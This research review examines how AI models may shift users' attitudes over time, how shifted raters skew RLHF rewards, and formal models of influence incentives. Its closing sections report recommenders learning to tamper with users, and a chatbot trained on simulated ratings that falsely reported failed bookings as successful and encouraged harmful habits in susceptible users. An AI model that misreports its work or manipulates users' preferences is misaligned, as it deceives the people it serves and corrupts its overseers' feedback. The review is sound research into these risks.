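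- **Frequency.** A subject scores 2 if it comes up at least once a week, 1 if it comes up less often but at least once in six months, and 0 if it is rarer than that.
- **Consistency.** A subject scores 2 if assistants nearly always push the same way, either towards one side of an issue or towards whatever the user already thinks. It scores 0 if the pushes cancel out.
- **Route.** Influence scores 2 if it works through what a person writes, chooses or repeatedly experiences, 1 if it works through a conversation about the subject, and 0 if it works through a passing mention.
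- **Correction.** A change scores 2 if daily life leaves it alone or reinforces it, and 0 if daily life usually reverses it.

### How often subjects come up

The trial of hidden arguments about universal basic income (UBI) gives the best figures on how often people have conversations with an assistant. Its 3,160 participants had 202,521 conversations in eight weeks, or about eight per person per week. At that rate, a user would have about 208 conversations in six months. The table multiplies those 208 conversations by the shares that Velez and colleagues report.

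| Subject | Share of conversations | Conversations per user in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | 9 |
| Economic problems | 1.8% | 4 |
| 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| War in Iran | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 0.04% | 0.08 |

At most about one user in twelve would discuss abortion even once. Users vary a lot around the averages, since a few people probably account for most of the political conversations. The economic figures may also be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the platform encouraged people to discuss the economy.

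Anthropic's data show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite its analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% involved politics, public policy or social issues of any kind, and about 0.51% involved elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. By comparison, guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's 2025 study. The two companies classify conversations differently, but personal advice clearly gives an assistant far more chances to influence someone than any single political issue does.

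### Which way assistants push

Assistants influence users most consistently by agreeing with them, so people who start with opposing views may move further apart. If Joan and her brother each consult an assistant about their quarrel, both may become surer that they are right. A survey that averaged their answers about who was to blame would show no change, even though both had drifted.

The evidence on policy views covers only a few subjects. In the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough, even when it had not been assigned a position. In the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues, models that edited social media posts usually moved the posts towards the "in favour" side.

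The UBI trial is another example. Velez and colleagues wrote matching instructions telling the assistant to argue for or against the policy. In early tests, the assistant raised UBI in 8 of 40 conversations when told to support it and in 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. The researchers revised the wording to narrow this gap, but in the first week of the trial, 29% of participants whose assistant supported UBI came across a mention of it, compared with 16% of those whose assistant opposed it. The opposing arguments also often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

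This may reflect a political leaning in the models, or it may be easier to mention a policy as a possible answer to someone's money problems than to bring it up only to criticise it. Hidden argument moved opponents of UBI more than supporters (0.057 SD against 0.022), but in the open conversation supporters moved more than opponents (0.42 SD against 0.22). This suggests how often and how directly the assistant argued mattered more than which group was easier to persuade, although the gap between the two hidden effects is small enough to be chance.

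In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all briefly moved people's values towards achievement and power. This is weak evidence of a general tendency because it comes from one experiment with one set of dilemmas.

An assistant's political influence can also weaken if users notice it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the stronger warning about ChatGPT's bias were 0.20 SD less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. An assistant that agrees with users is less likely to put them off, since they tend to describe it as fair.

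### Nine cases in order

The scores below are for a user like Joan, who uses an assistant for writing, advice and occasional questions about the news. They are judgements, and many could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Case | Strength | Frequency | Consistency | Route | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to confide in | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Who was right in a particular quarrel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
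| What counts as good prose | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Confidence in one's own judgement | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| A choice of product | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| A low-profile policy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Achievement against care for others | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Honesty, held without reasons | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Abortion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding the scores is a simplification, because even a weak attitude can't drift if the subject never comes up. Multiplying them accounts for this and gives the same order, except that the last three cases tie at 0. Doubling the weight of any one factor still leaves confiding first or joint first and abortion last. The totals show only the order, so a total of 8 doesn't mean twice as much drift as a total of 4.

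The next table gives the prediction for each case. The quality of the evidence is a separate matter from the score.

| Case | Prediction | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to confide in | More people choose the assistant and fewer choose a person | Using it teaches them that it is supportive and always available | Good: a randomised 28-day trial, though of stated choices |
| A particular quarrel | People become surer they were right and less willing to make up | Assistants usually take the user's side | Good in comparison with a critical assistant, weak in comparison with a neutral one |
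| Good prose | People come to like the assistant's style in other writing too | They accept its wording every week | Weak: experiments measured drafts, not later taste |
| Own judgement | Confidence rises slightly | The assistant keeps agreeing | Mixed: it rose in short experiments but not clearly over three weeks |
| Product | The purchase changes easily, and the taste behind it much less | People work out what they want while comparing | Good for choices in general, weak for assistants |
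| Low-profile policy | Opinion moves if the user raises the subject, and barely moves otherwise | Few people have firm views, but the subject is rare | Good: several large experiments |
| Achievement against care | Priorities shift during a decision, then return | Everyday life restores them | Fair: one experiment with 200 people |
| Honesty | Judgements of particular acts move, but the standard stays | People rarely hear arguments against honesty | Weak: one small AI experiment and older studies without AI |
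| Abortion | Almost no change | Most views are firm and the subject hardly comes up | Good on frequency, weak on resistance |

Confiding scores only 1 for strength because people have long-standing habits of talking to friends, though few have a settled view about confiding in AI. It scores 2 for correction because someone who stops calling a friend also loses a person who might have changed their mind about the assistant.

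Two follow-up studies raise the correction score for low-profile policies from 0 to 1. Sheen (2025) had people discuss legal kidney markets or free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and the overall change in their attitudes was still present after 18 weeks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated UK policies again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, about 14% of its original size.

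If people kept 84% of a shift each week, as the social media pilot suggested, only about 2% would be left after five months. Part of the effect therefore seems to last much longer. If 14% of each weekly shift of 0.01 SD never faded, the total shift after six months would be about 0.09 SD instead of 0.06 SD.

The evidence on honesty mostly concerns particular acts, such as a manager promoting a relative. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* could make judgements stricter or more lenient. Among 26 people who had considered some acts fairly harmless, ratings of immorality rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale and reached 4.7 two weeks later. As with the shift towards leniency, part of this rise may be extreme ratings moving back towards the middle.

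A ranking of which attitudes are most likely to change may not hold for behavior. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the strategies from which people said they learned most also changed their attitudes most (a correlation of 0.85 across eight strategies), but how much people said they learned had no clear relation to whether they signed (−0.16).

### Whether attitude strength predicts AI influence

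The strength scores are based on the assumption that an AI can change weak attitudes more easily than strong ones. In the UBI trial, Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect of hidden argument depended on how far people started from the midpoint of the scale. The effect changed by −0.007 SD for each point of distance, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.05.

This result is only about how extreme people's answers were. Extremity doesn't measure how much they cared about the policy, how certain they were, or whether they saw it as a moral issue. Someone can strongly agree with a basic income because it sounds kind and never think about it again, while another person might choose the midpoint after years of worrying about both poverty and taxes. The researchers also averaged several earlier answers, so a person who chose 2 one week and 4 the next would count as exactly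 in the middle.

The test was also too imprecise to detect a plausible difference. If people one point from the midpoint moved by 0.034 SD and people two points away didn't move at all, the effect would change by −0.034 SD per point, which is well inside the confidence interval. The open conversation gave a better test because its effect was larger. There, people moved 0.078 SD less for each point further from the midpoint, but this difference was no longer reliable without the people who had started neutral.

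Other experiments also focused on extremity. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), neither people's initial opinion nor its strength predicted how far a language model moved them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) sorted debate topics by how far 20 raters' opinions lay from the midpoint on average. Whether to keep the penny in circulation was a low-strength topic, and whether colleges should consider race in admissions was a high-strength one. In the published version of that experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and Gallotti (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to topics of low, medium or high strength. These categories describe how extreme other people's opinions were, so they can't show whether a debater's own certainty or concern made them harder to persuade.

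Extremity is also hard to study because people who strongly oppose a statement have more room on the scale to move towards it than people who already half agree. In Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments, people who initially disagreed shifted by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points overall. The extra room could hide some resistance among people with extreme views.

**Knowledge** seems to give little protection. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people harder to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested 14 listener characteristics and found that only two, initial attitude and knowledge of the issue, reliably changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The advantage was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4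 among better informed ones. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders and don't show how far it moved each group.

The biggest gap in the evidence is still on **certainty, importance and moral conviction**. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured all three, along with how carefully people had thought about the issue, but its main analysis compares topics and does not use these measures. Its 483 American participants read search results and listened to an AI-generated podcast on one of six topics. On abortion, gun control and immigration, 45.5% of people kept exactly the same attitude and 14.5% switched sides. On phone radiation, social networks and obesity, 37.5% kept the same attitude and 18.5% switched. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but with about 240 people in each group, either could be chance.

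The data for a better test may already exist. In two of their UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how confident people were in their attitude and how important they considered the issue, so that models could personalise their arguments. If a conversation moved uncertain people by 0.45 SD and certain people by 0.27 SD, researchers would need about 970 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four groups would be certain and uncertain people, with and without a persuasive conversation. The two experiments had more than 47,000 participants in total.

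Repeated conversations with an AI don't necessarily weaken a conviction. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with an AI once a week for four weeks. Participants' conviction in their original position stayed fairly steady. But the researchers measured it only after each conversation and had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, so the study can't rule out a shift during the first session.

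Personality does not reliably predict who will change. Carrillo and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking reported more change in their opinions. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that such people were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect.

The evidence that holding a view strongly protects people from AI influence is weaker than the older research on persuasion would suggest. But leaving out the strength scores changes the ranking only by dropping honesty to a tie with abortion. The predictions depend mainly on how often a subject comes up, how consistently the assistant pushes and what happens afterwards.

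### Results that would refute the predictions

The prediction about confiding would be wrong if people who discussed personal matters with an assistant for six months were no more likely to take their next real problem to an assistant than people who had not used one. It would also be wrong if the preference disappeared within a few weeks after they stopped.

To test the prediction about quarrels, researchers would need to have people return to the same dispute over several weeks with an ordinary assistant, a neutral assistant or no assistant. If people using the ordinary assistant became no surer of being right than the others, its agreement would not be hardening their views. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect on blame after a single conversation. Their three-week trial also found no clear effect on whether people thought they were better than average, so the prediction about confidence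 in one's own judgement is the closest to failing. Another null result over several months would justify moving that prediction down the list.

Researchers could test taste in prose fairly easily by having users and non-users rate unlabelled passages by human writers after several months, with some passages close to the assistant's style. If both groups gave the same ratings, users would probably be accepting the assistant's wording for convenience rather than coming to prefer it. To test taste in products, researchers could randomise a recommendation and have people choose again weeks later without help. A large, lasting preference for the recommended kind of product would show that taste changes more than predicted.

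Testing the policy predictions requires comparing issues at equal exposure. Participants could report how important each issue is to them and how much they see it as a moral issue, then have equally long conversations about abortion and a little-known policy. If people with strong moral convictions about abortion changed their views as much as people with no firm view of the other policy, strong conviction would offer no protection against drift, and abortion would rank low only because people discuss it with assistants less often. Its ranking could then rise quickly if people began to ask about it more.

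The predictions about values would be wrong if users ranked achievement further above care for others than non-users did when tested on days they had not used the assistant. For honesty, the decisive test is whether people who often ask an assistant to help them justify small lies come to consider honesty itself less important. If they did, their values would have changed as well as their judgements of particular acts.

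## How shifted users change the reward signal

If months of use lead people to like an assistant's prose, or its habit of taking their side, their ratings will reward more of both. This can happen even when training does not reward changing users. The problem is more serious if the training objective rewards influence, so that a system scores higher by changing what people want than by giving them what they originally wanted. Choosing raters more carefully could correct skewed ratings, but it would not fix such an objective.

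### Ratings from people who have already shifted

Suppose an assistant can give personal advice in two styles. Style A assures users that they are right, and style B asks how the other person sees the situation. Among people the assistant hasn't influenced, 40% prefer style A, compared with 80% of people who have grown used to it. All figures in this example are invented.

If a fraction f of the raters has shifted, the share who prefer style A is p = 0.4 + 0.4f. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. With only two styles, the learned difference in reward is the log-odds of the choice:

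reward for A − reward for B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

When no raters have shifted, the difference is ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, so training favours style B. When a quarter of raters have shifted, p is 0.5 and the difference is zero. Above a quarter, training favours style A, even if most raters have not shifted and most of the unshifted raters still prefer B.

The assistant then writes more answers in style A, which shifts more raters. Suppose training makes the odds of an answer in style A equal to the square of the odds that a rater prefers it. A moderate penalty for straying from the original model would produce this relationship if that model used both styles equally. Suppose also that the fraction of raters who shift is 0.6 times the share of answers in style A.

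| Training round | Raters who have shifted | Raters who prefer A | Reward for A minus B | Answers then written in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40.0% | −0.41 | 31% |
| 2 | 18% | 47.4% | −0.10 | 45% |
| 3 | 27% | 50.7% | +0.03 | 51% |
| 4 | 31% | 52.4% | +0.09 | 55% |
| Eventually | 35% | 53.8% | +0.15 | 58% |

Style A ends up ahead, although the original raters disliked it by 60 to 40. If people were less easily influenced, with a multiplier of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the process would stop with 18% of raters shifted and style B still ahead. In this example, style A overtakes style B only if the multiplier is above 0.5.

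Stronger optimisation makes the starting point matter more. If training had no penalty and always chose the higher-scoring style, an assistant that wrote only in style B would shift nobody, and 60% of raters would still prefer B. An assistant that wrote only in style A would shift 60% of raters, and 64% would then prefer A. Either developer could cite the ratings as proof that it had chosen the right style.

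Real shifts may be too small to reverse a clear preference. If people's liking for style A follows a bell curve, raising the share who prefer it from 40% to 50% takes an average shift of 0.25 SD. If effects fade at the rate seen in the social media pilot, weekly shifts of 0.01 SD would level off at a total of about 0.06 SD, raising the share only to about 42%. But the same total shift would reverse a 48-to-52 split, and reward models learn from many close choices.

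### Whether repeated training settles down

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on predictions that can change what they predict. People respond to a deployed model, and their responses change the data for the next round of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies this idea to repeated rounds of RLHF. An existing theorem guarantees that retraining will settle on a single reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data. RLHF generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slight change in scores can greatly change which answers training favours. Retraining may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

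That analysis doesn't require raters to change, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes this change in its model. Users pick a favourite from several outputs, and the developer retrains on the picks. Users' tastes then move part of the way towards the average features of the new outputs.

When the developer trains only on users' picks, any output with a large enough early advantage eventually crowds out the rest, and users' tastes come to match it. Which output dominates can therefore depend on the starting point. Showing users more options at a time speeds up this convergence because it makes their selection stricter.

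Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source makes retraining reach the same outcome from every starting point. By the paper's bound on how sensitive retraining is, this is guaranteed only if outside data make up more than five sixths of the mix, even when users choose almost at random. Less outside data may be enough in practice. Wei and colleagues tested their results on image generators and on GPT-2, an early language model, but they assumed how users' tastes change rather than measuring it in real people.

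Ratings from people who have never used the assistant could serve as the outside data. In the two-style example, non-users would prefer style A 40% of the time and the pool of users about 54%, so comparing the groups would reveal the shift. But non-users may differ from users in other ways, and they become harder to find as more people use the assistant.

Beliefs can circulate in a similar way. In a model by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, an AI learns from what its users believe and repeats it back to them. Users treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The group is certain to end up with a false belief if

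number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1.

Users in this model also keep observing the world for themselves, but their own evidence grows steadily while the recycled evidence compounds. Above the threshold, the recycled evidence therefore comes to outweigh their own. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Large populations cross it less easily than this suggests, since people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a poll of five million people with a private discussion among five friends.

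In an analysis of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, the range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, although in other cases it rose. These falls are only weak evidence of a feedback loop, because a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

### When ratings change but preferences do not

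People's ratings can also change because they use a different rule to turn what they want into a choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can teach people such rules. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Everyone learned the same scoring system, so differences between the groups came from how people applied it.

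The researchers tried to steer participants towards one of two rules. "Partial return" adds up the points earned on the part of a route that is shown. "Regret" measures how far the decisions fall short of the best ones available. Winning the lottery scores well on partial return but badly on regret, because buying the ticket was a mistake.

In an experiment with about 40 people per group, displaying either figure beside each route moved people's choices towards the corresponding rule, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate either figure also worked, with ten people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people follow partial return slightly more closely than asking which path they preferred. A question about better decision-making had no statistically reliable effect, but each group had only nine people, which may have been too few to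 reveal one.

The training carried over to a second game for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that people got tired from working out regret while learning a new game. They wanted people's choices to fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, and most of the methods produced better reward functions. Training in partial return was an exception when people stayed with the same game.

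An assistant could teach a rule like this by accident. If Joan is asked to rate each answer by whether it made her feel better, she may start to judge advice by its immediate effect. Her ratings would shift towards reassurance even if she still cared as much about making up with her brother. Users' beliefs about the system can also affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people to think differently about an AI agent's abilities changed the preferences they gave. A developer who sees ratings change over six months therefore can't assume that users want something different.

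### A model in which actions can change the person

Whether changing people pays depends on who scores the result. The DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues makes this explicit. It has five parts.

- **S** is the set of possible situations outside the person. For Joan, a situation s includes what she and the assistant have said so far and whether she has rung her brother.
- **Θ** (capital theta) is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and mood.
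- **A** is the set of actions the system can take, such as the replies it could write.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)** is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)** is the reward that a person in state θ assigns to that step.

With R_θ, the reward for a given step can depend on the person's state, whereas the standard model has a single reward function. The system's action can also affect which state determines the reward.

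θ can change without a change in the person's preferences or values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them at that moment. Existing methods also pick up mistakes, passing moods and hunger, so a person's reward function for offers of breakfast could appear to change once they have eaten.

The remaining definitions compare a system's effects with what would happen if it did nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the inaction policy always chooses to do nothing. The natural evolution is the probabilities of the paths the person's cognitive state could take under the inaction policy. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

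This is the same kind of comparison that defines drift. It also covers side effects, so an influence incentive can exist even when the change in the person adds nothing to the reward.

Doing nothing is hard to define for an assistant, because it could mean refusing to answer, giving a neutral answer or not existing at all. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as the inaction policy and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

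### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In another of their examples, a system repeatedly chooses whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob scores each showing at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. For simplicity, suppose doing nothing always earns 0.

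One apparently reasonable objective is real-time reward, which scores each step according to what the person wants at that step:

total = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

The horizon, H, is the number of steps that count towards the total reward. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, the first showing earns −100 and each later one earns +100, so the total is 100(H − 2). That is −100 over one step, 0 over two and 800 over ten. For any horizon above two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

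Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems to maximise total engagement optimises roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

If Bob really hates the idea, −100 may be too mild. He could make his objection grow with the horizon, so that later rewards never outweighed it. But the converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and the original Bob could raise his again, with no natural place to stop.

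Real-time reward can favour influence that the user opposes in every state. Suppose a user in an ordinary mood gives a plain answer 5 points and flattery 0. Flattery puts the user in a generous mood, in which a plain answer earns 25 and flattery earns 20. The user prefers plain answers in both moods, yet three plain answers earn 15 points in total, while two rounds of flattery followed by a plain answer earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The numbers and the switch between two states come from an abstract example by Carroll and colleagues, and the moods are added here for illustration.

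### Why weak attitudes are cheaper targets

Bob changes after a single showing, but most people would take longer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and that once Bob has changed he stays changed as long as the showings continue. The system pays the cost of −100 at every step until it succeeds. Over H steps, the expected number of steps Bob spends in his natural state is

1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^(H−1) = (1 − (1 − q)^H) / q.

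Each of these steps earns −100 and every other step earns +100, so persistent influence earns an average of

100[H − 2(1 − (1 − q)^H) / q].

When q is 1, this breaks even at two steps, as before. When q is 0.1, it first yields a net gain at 17 steps. A system that can tell whether an attempt has worked could do better by trying once and giving up if it fails. Its average reward is then −100 + 100q(H − 1), which is positive when H is greater than 1 + 1/q.

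| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Persistent influence first pays at | Trying once first pays at | Total from persistent influence over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 steps | 3 steps | 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 4 steps | 4 steps | 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 7 steps | 6 steps | 1,203 |
| 0.1 | 17 steps | 12 steps | 243 |
| 0.05 | 33 steps | 22 steps | −566 |

These calculations are illustrative and don't describe any real system. The exact thresholds also depend on the rewards. If doing nothing earned 10 points a step instead of 0, persistent influence with a success rate of 0.1 would first become worthwhile at 20 steps instead of 17.

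A weaker attitude should mean a higher q. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how choosing changes preferences and concludes that it does so most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. If the same is true of other kinds of influence, an objective that rewards changing people will favour changing weak attitudes first, because the effort is rewarded sooner.

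Strength could also raise the cost of a failed attempt. People who consider an issue important get more upset when someone attacks their view, so they might score an attempt at −200 instead of −100. In general, trying once pays if

H > 1 + C / (qG),

where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the reward for each step after it succeeds. Doubling the cost therefore has the same effect on this threshold as halving the chance of success.

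But changing an attitude that is easy to change may not increase the assistant's reward. Joan has hardly thought about whether the city should lease its car parks, so an assistant could probably sway her. If her view has no effect on how she rates the assistant, though, swaying her won't increase its reward. The incentive to change attitudes should be strongest for those that are easy to change and affect approval, such as how much reassurance she expects or whether she would rather confide in the assistant than in a friend. The evidence that strong attitudes protect people from AI influence is also weaker than this model assumes.

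### How the horizon affects the incentive

Bob's case suggests that influencing the user increases total reward when the horizon is long enough, and Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of simple settings. In these settings, the person has two possible reward functions, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the change from one reward function to the other is permanent. Their Theorem 1 states that if the long-run average real-time reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is sufficiently long.

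The proof works because changing the person loses a fixed amount of reward, while the benefit grows with every step. If the change loses 5,000 points and then earns two extra points a step, the total gain exceeds the loss after 2,500 steps. A long enough horizon can make up for any initial loss, however small the gain per step.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. It doesn't strictly apply to most users either, because their shifts tend to fade. A system would have to keep renewing its influence, and each renewal could reduce its reward. Influence would then increase total reward only if it added more than the renewals took away.

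A shorter horizon isn't necessarily safer. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the horizon has three separate effects, which don't all work in the same direction.

Training over a longer horizon lets an assistant learn more kinds of influence. If it takes 50 conversations to make someone dependent on an assistant, an assistant trained with a horizon of ten conversations cannot learn how to do it.

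Influencing a user often lowers reward at first, as it does with Bob. A longer horizon leaves more time to make up the loss.

A system that optimizes over a longer horizon can also account for delayed harm. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more than ordinary news at first but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations earn less. Suppose ordinary news earns 10 points and clickbait earns 12, but everything earns only 5 once the user is disillusioned. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, however, starting with clickbait earns 12 + 5 + 5 = 22 points, while showing ordinary news throughout earns 30.

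Even then, the best plan for a fixed session is to show ordinary news until the last step and then show clickbait, which earns a reward of 32, because the harm comes after the session ends. A system that has no fixed end and always looks at least two steps ahead keeps showing ordinary news, because it never reaches a last step.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn how to make users addicted. As the horizon lengthens, the incentive for influence can also appear and then disappear. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and isn't worthwhile with two to five. It is the best policy from six to 15 steps, but no longer at 16, because its rewards shrink over time.

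Standard RLHF for assistants scores one reply at a time, so its horizon seems very short. This limits some kinds of influence, but flattery can still raise the score of the reply that contains it. The horizon may be longer than it seems if the score depends on later events. For example, a developer might predict which reply makes a user most likely to return next month, choose that reply, and retrain the predictor on what users do.

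Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning over the whole period. Good predictions are hard to make and users' circumstances change, so a real system may never reach that policy. But an assistant retrained this way could come to favour influence that takes a month to increase its reward, even though it chooses only one reply at a time.

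## Whether systems trained on user feedback learn to shape users

Even if a training objective rewards influencing users, the system may not learn to do it. It might never try the actions that would influence them, or the reward might come too late for the learning algorithm to link it to those actions. Experiments can test whether a system has learned to influence users, but they need to separate three behaviours that can all raise its score.

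- **Gaming a rating.** The system gets a better rating without giving better help. For example, an assistant might tell Joan that it has booked her train when the booking failed.
- **Exploiting a susceptible user.** The system gives worse advice to people who will reward it. It might encourage Joan to cut off her brother because she seems to want permission, while advising a calmer user to ring him.
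- **Changing what a user wants.** The system alters a person's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. After six months, Joan might want reassurance where she once wanted candour.

An assistant could game Joan's ratings or exploit her without changing her preferences, so evidence that it does either doesn't show that it has learned to cause drift.

### Recommender systems with simulated users

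Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the articles, posts or videos that people see. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

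Counting only the immediate reward for each action during training is an imperfect safeguard, because systems can still learn to act in ways that raise later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a system repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting earns half a point more now, but cooperating earns a full point more on the next step. A system that considers only immediate reward should defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then ran many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this change, the systems often cooperated, although nobody had trained them to look ahead. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when the selection took place, so they tended to survive.

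The same could happen if a developer trains assistants on single replies but keeps whichever version brings most people back after a week.

In a toy news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among copies of the system made predictions more accurate but changed simulated readers' interests faster and further. They tried moving systems between copies of the environment so that no system could benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in the small game but didn't work well in the news recommender.

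Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether developers could predict such shifts and penalise them. They trained a model on records of simulated users' choices to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. They then rewarded the recommender for

value under current tastes + value under starting tastes + value under natural tastes.

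Natural tastes are the ones users would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which roughly approximates how their tastes would have evolved without the system. The table shows the total value of what users chose, judged by each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
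| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value to users when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty prevented most of this loss but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might be unwilling to accept. The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their predictive model instead of on the simulated users, which is encouraging because a real developer can't observe users' tastes directly. But the method still relies on an accurate account of how people choose, and it penalises welcome changes, such as a love of opera that random recommendations would never have produced.

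*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the difference between changing users and only serving them. It compares the policy a system learned with the one it would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting what the paper calls user tampering.

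Their simulated system recommended 30 political articles to each user. Seeing articles from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side. The system learned to identify which side a user was on, show mostly opposing articles for about a quarter of the session, and then switch to articles from the user's own side.

This can increase total clicks. Suppose someone clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing them 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If showing ten right-wing articles first raised their click rate for left-wing ones to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, those ten and the 20 left-wing articles that followed would get an average of 1 + 15 = 16 clicks.

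Repeated training led to tampering even though a simpler strategy earned about as many clicks. That strategy tried sources at random for ten articles and then kept to the most successful one.

In all three studies, the researchers programmed how users would change and created conditions in which influencing them could increase the algorithm's reward. The simulations show that learning algorithms can discover and use this influence, but not how strongly real people would respond to it.

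### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested language models in a similar way. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

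Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking failed, the model learned to game its rating by saying the booking had succeeded, because the simulated users could not see the error and rated bad news poorly. In conversations about personal problems, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

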